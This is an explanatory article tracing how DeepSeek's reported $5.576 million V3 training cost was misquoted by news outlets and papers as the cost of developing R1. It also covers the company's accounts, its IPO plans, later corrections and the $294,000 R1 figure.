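Revenue plus net loss roughly measures a company's recorded costs, if taxes and other income are small. For DeepSeek in 2025, that sum was about 980 million yuan, or $146 million. This is less than a third of Lambert's figure of $500 million a year, even though DeepSeek was also serving the many users R1 had attracted.

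DeepSeek's recorded costs are harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's hardware estimates. If DeepSeek had owned $1.6 billion of servers and written them off over four years, depreciation would have added $400 million to its costs in 2025, nearly three times the total it recorded. Hardware worth $500 million would have added $125 million, leaving only $21 million for all other costs, including staff and electricity. Either the estimates were too high or much of the hardware was on High-Flyer's books. The second explanation is quite possible, since High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, two years before it set up DeepSeek, and the two companies shared their chips.

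DeepSeek's 2025 accounts only loosely support treating $146 million as a ceiling on what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek built V3 in 2024 or earlier, when its spending could have been higher or lower. If High-Flyer supplied chips for free or below cost, DeepSeek's accounts would understate the resources that went into the model. But the 2025 total also includes serving users and building later models, which were not part of developing V3. The numbers also come from unnamed people rather than published accounts.

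The 2026 spending has even less bearing on V3, because the $5.576 million is the price of a run that ended in 2024, and DeepSeek was a much larger company by 2026. It spent about 16 times as much on infrastructure per month as in 2025, and in June it completed its first outside funding round, worth about 50 billion yuan. Most of the 11 billion yuan it spent must have gone on equipment that it will write off over several years, because its recorded costs for the seven months were only about 1.2 billion yuan.

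DeepSeek may publish audited accounts if it goes public. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired a bank to prepare a stock market listing. The bank had begun due diligence but had not yet signed the formal pre-listing agreement, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). An earlier article, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, described a plan to finish the financial report by the end of December and apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027. A Chinese prospectus normally covers the last three full years, so one filed on that schedule would include 2024, the year DeepSeek trained V3. It would show the company's research spending for that year, but DeepSeek would not have to break the total down by model.

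## How the figure was quoted without its caveat

DeepSeek wrote in December 2024 that the $5.576 million covered only the final training run. A month later, news reports gave it as the amount the company had spent developing its model. Some specialists had already quoted the number without its caveat, but the larger errors came after DeepSeek released R1, for which it had published no training cost.

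### From the report to the fall in Nvidia's shares

The first people to quote the figure had read the report. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, called $5,576,000 an "estimated cost" and concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million!" Willison didn't mention the excluded research, but correctly described the figure as a training cost. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B in GPU-hours rather than dollars. Both totals count chip time spent training the released model, so the comparison is fair.

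Nathan Lambert was already objecting to looser uses of the figure before R1 came out. In Interconnects, he contrasted the cost of running DeepSeek for a year with "the $5.5M numbers tossed around for this model".

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and people wanted to know what it had cost to train. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the cost "remains unknown". DeepSeek had published a figure only for V3.

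On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's download chart and investors were selling technology shares. Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025) reported that Nvidia fell just under 17% and lost $592.7 billion in market value, a one-day record for a Wall Street stock.

The training cost had been public for a month before the fall, so it can't be the whole explanation, though some later articles blamed it. Associated Press' *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?* (2025) traced the panic to the R1 paper and gave no training cost. It quoted the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who thought "the price points freaked people out". Those are the prices customers pay to use R1, which DeepSeek said were 20 to 50 times lower than o1's. A low price for users and a low training cost are separate claims, but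 both suggested that AI companies might need fewer of Nvidia's chips, and many reports conflated them.

Much of that day's coverage included the training figure. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S* and Dawn all used it. Fortune (2025) published an article questioning it.

| Report | Date | Words used | Model | Did the caveat appear? |
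|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 27 January | "spent only $5.6 million developing its model" | not named | No |
| Fortune | 27 January | "wildly misleading" as a price for R1 | R1 | Yes, quoted by an investor |
| Dawn | 28 January | "spending less than $6 million" | V3 | No |
| Scientific American | edited 28 January | "made its new model for less than $6 million" | R1 | No, but an outside expert doubted the figure |

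Fortune's website carried the first two articles on the same day, one with the caveat and the other with a sentence that contradicted it. The AFP version also spread well beyond Fortune. For instance, the Nigerian broadcaster Channels Television printed the same sentence the next day in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025).

### What the misquotations changed

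AFP's sentence dropped the caveat, presented an assumed rent as money spent, referred to the final training run as "developing", and called the sum "peanuts" compared with the billions that American companies had put into AI. Other reports made one or two of these changes, and many also attributed V3's figure to R1.

DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing its chip time at an assumed rental rate, and did not say what it had actually paid. Once reporters wrote that DeepSeek "said it spent" $5.6 million, evidence that it had spent more on hardware looked like evidence that it had lied.

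The Week (2025) described the cost of V3's final training run as the cost of developing the model, reporting that many analysts were sceptical of the "purported $5.6 million development cost". The analysts were right to doubt that anyone could develop V3 for that sum, but DeepSeek had never claimed to have done so.

The Nightly's *DeepSeek*, an Australian article that used material from CNBC, reported that Bernstein's analysts doubted DeepSeek had built its tool for less than $6 million and asked whether the figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had stated that exclusion in the sentence after the dollar total. *How DeepSeek Did It* likewise credited "some observers" with pointing out that the figure excluded research and other costs. When readers learn of the exclusion only from critics, they can easily conclude that DeepSeek concealed it.

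**Some sources attributed V3's figure to R1.** TechSpot wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 2,048 H800s at a cost of $5.576 million, but both numbers come from the V3 report. *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on using language models to write long documents, includes an apparently machine-written sample report that makes the same mistake, giving R1 "estimated training costs of approximately $5.58 million". The same sentence calls this a fraction of the "development investment" in GPT-4, so it also compares a training cost with a development cost.

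The cost of one training run was compared with American companies' total infrastructure spending. Mok objected to this in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for Stanford University, because that spending pays for buying chips and building data centres, which also serve users after training is over. Dividing it by the cost of one run is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently either side trains its models.

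Some academic papers left out the caveat but otherwise reported the figure correctly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* correctly attributes the figure to V3 and puts it at 1/50th of the cost of comparable models, which implies about $280 million for each of them. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic disciplines use language models, also gives V3's cost as $5.6 million, but compares it with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which is only 9 to 18 times as much. Neither passage says whether the larger sums include research. The elevenfold gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B is a sounder comparison because it uses the same method for both models.

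### Whether DeepSeek misled people

After SemiAnalysis published its estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending, TweakTown ran an article headlined *DeepSeek misled the AI market*. According to the article, DeepSeek had stated that "it only cost $6 million" to create a model as good as o1. DeepSeek had not said this, and it first published an estimate of R1's training cost in September 2025, as CTV News reported. TweakTown's only other evidence was a comparison between the supposed R1 figure and the cost of all the company's servers, though the two measure different things.

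Lambert's criticism was more careful, and Lambert later narrowed it. In the original post, Lambert called it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rent of the chips in its final run, and said that "the cited numbers are not yet true". After a reader objected, Lambert added a note explaining that this mostly referred to the public reaction, because DeepSeek "explicitly states that the costs are not the full picture", and quoted the caveat in full. Lambert left the word "deceptive" in place, so the objection to the method still stands.

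Gavin Baker, the investor whom Fortune quoted, thought the exclusion was so large that disclosing it hardly helped. He cited DeepSeek's sentence and added, "Other than that Mrs. Lincoln, how was the play?" The joke is a fair response to the people Baker had seen using the figure as the cost of creating R1, but it is less fair to the V3 report, which gave it as the cost of a training run.

Mok found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's cost claims but thought the company had chosen to report them in a way that made it look as economical as possible. The wording of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* supports this. The paragraph with the dollar total opens by emphasising "again" how economical the training was, and it gives the exclusion one sentence. It uses the word "only" four times: for the hours per trillion tokens, the total hours, the $5.576 million, and what the figure covers.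 The list of contributions that follows includes the phrase "an economical cost of only 2.664M" GPU-hours.

That emphasis is a reason to criticise DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain most of the errors. Journalists and other writers added the claims that DeepSeek had spent the money, that the money had paid for developing the model, and that the figure applied to R1. Anyone who read the paragraph with the dollar total would have seen the caveat, but reporters who worked from other articles, as many probably did on a day of falling markets, would not have.

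DeepSeek could have corrected the errors but had reason not to hurry, since they made the company look better. According to Mok, the company had "gone quiet" for the Lunar New Year just after the market fell.

### Corrections, and errors in the corrections

The German technology site heise published the clearest correction. Its article *DeepSeek* called the $2 rate a hypothetical rental cost, showed how it produced the $5.6 million, and quoted the caveat as the developers' own before turning to SemiAnalysis's estimates. It also pointed out that the R1 paper gave no information about hardware, so the figure of 2,048 chips applied only to V3.

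Scientific American edited its article on 28 January to "better clarify" the figures for R1's cost and size. The edited version still attributes the cost to R1. It includes a warning from Ashlesha Nesarikar, head of the AI company Plano Intelligence, that the number might not reflect the cost of building such a model from scratch and might instead be the price of fine-tuning an existing one. The figure did leave out some costs, but 96% of it was for pre-training, which is training from scratch.

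Other corrections had similar problems. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* explained that the $6 million was for GPU time and excluded research, but it said the GPU time was for pre-training alone and didn't mention that DeepSeek had disclosed the exclusion. Its opening paragraph also attributed the figure to R1. Mok described the V3 report accurately but put the price of 50,000 H800s at $50 million, or $1,000 a chip, when an H100 sold for about $30,000.

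### The $294,000 figure for R1

In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplementary material put the cost of training R1 on 512 H800s at $294,000. If DeepSeek again assumed $2 an hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days on those chips. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the same training.

The $294,000 figure leaves out the training of the base model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the computing behind R1 includes nearly all of V3's final run. The two stages together cost about $5.9 million, so people who had attributed V3's figure to R1 in January were close to the right amount by accident. Anyone who quoted $294,000 as the full cost of training R1 left out about 95% of it.

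Some reporters explained this. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said the $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also said that the figure excluded V3, for which it gave estimates of between tens of millions and several hundred million dollars. Even the low end of that range is well above DeepSeek's $5.576 million for the final run, so The Decoder was apparently comparing the cost of one training stage with estimates for the whole project.

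Others repeated the January mistakes with a smaller number. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* said "we finally know what it took" to train the model, and listed $294,000 and 512 chips. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* gave the cost as $294,000 "all told" and compared it with Dario Amodei's projection that a new model could one day cost $100 billion. That projection was for building an entire model, whereas the $294,000 covered only the last stage of training R1.

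Even heise, which had explained the V3 figure carefully, described R1's cost in *Deepseek-R1* as "once again significantly lower than previous estimates". This makes it sound as though DeepSeek had lowered an earlier figure, when the R1 figure was for different work. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* called the sum far below estimates for American competitors. Those competitors' models also needed a base model, and someone had to pay to train it.

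### The figure in 2026

People and AI systems were still quoting the V3 figure in 2026, with mixed accuracy. *DeepResearchEval*, published that January, includes a machine-written sentence that gave V3's cost as about $5.6 million without the caveat. Neither the AI fact-checker that examined the sentence nor the human judge objected to the omission.

The fact-checker made the opposite mistake when it called the dollar figure a community estimate that was not in the V3 report. The only part of the report it quoted was the abstract, which gives no price, and that may explain the mistake.

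By contrast, the October 2026 paper *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives the $5.576 million as an estimate for R1's base model and says it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments".
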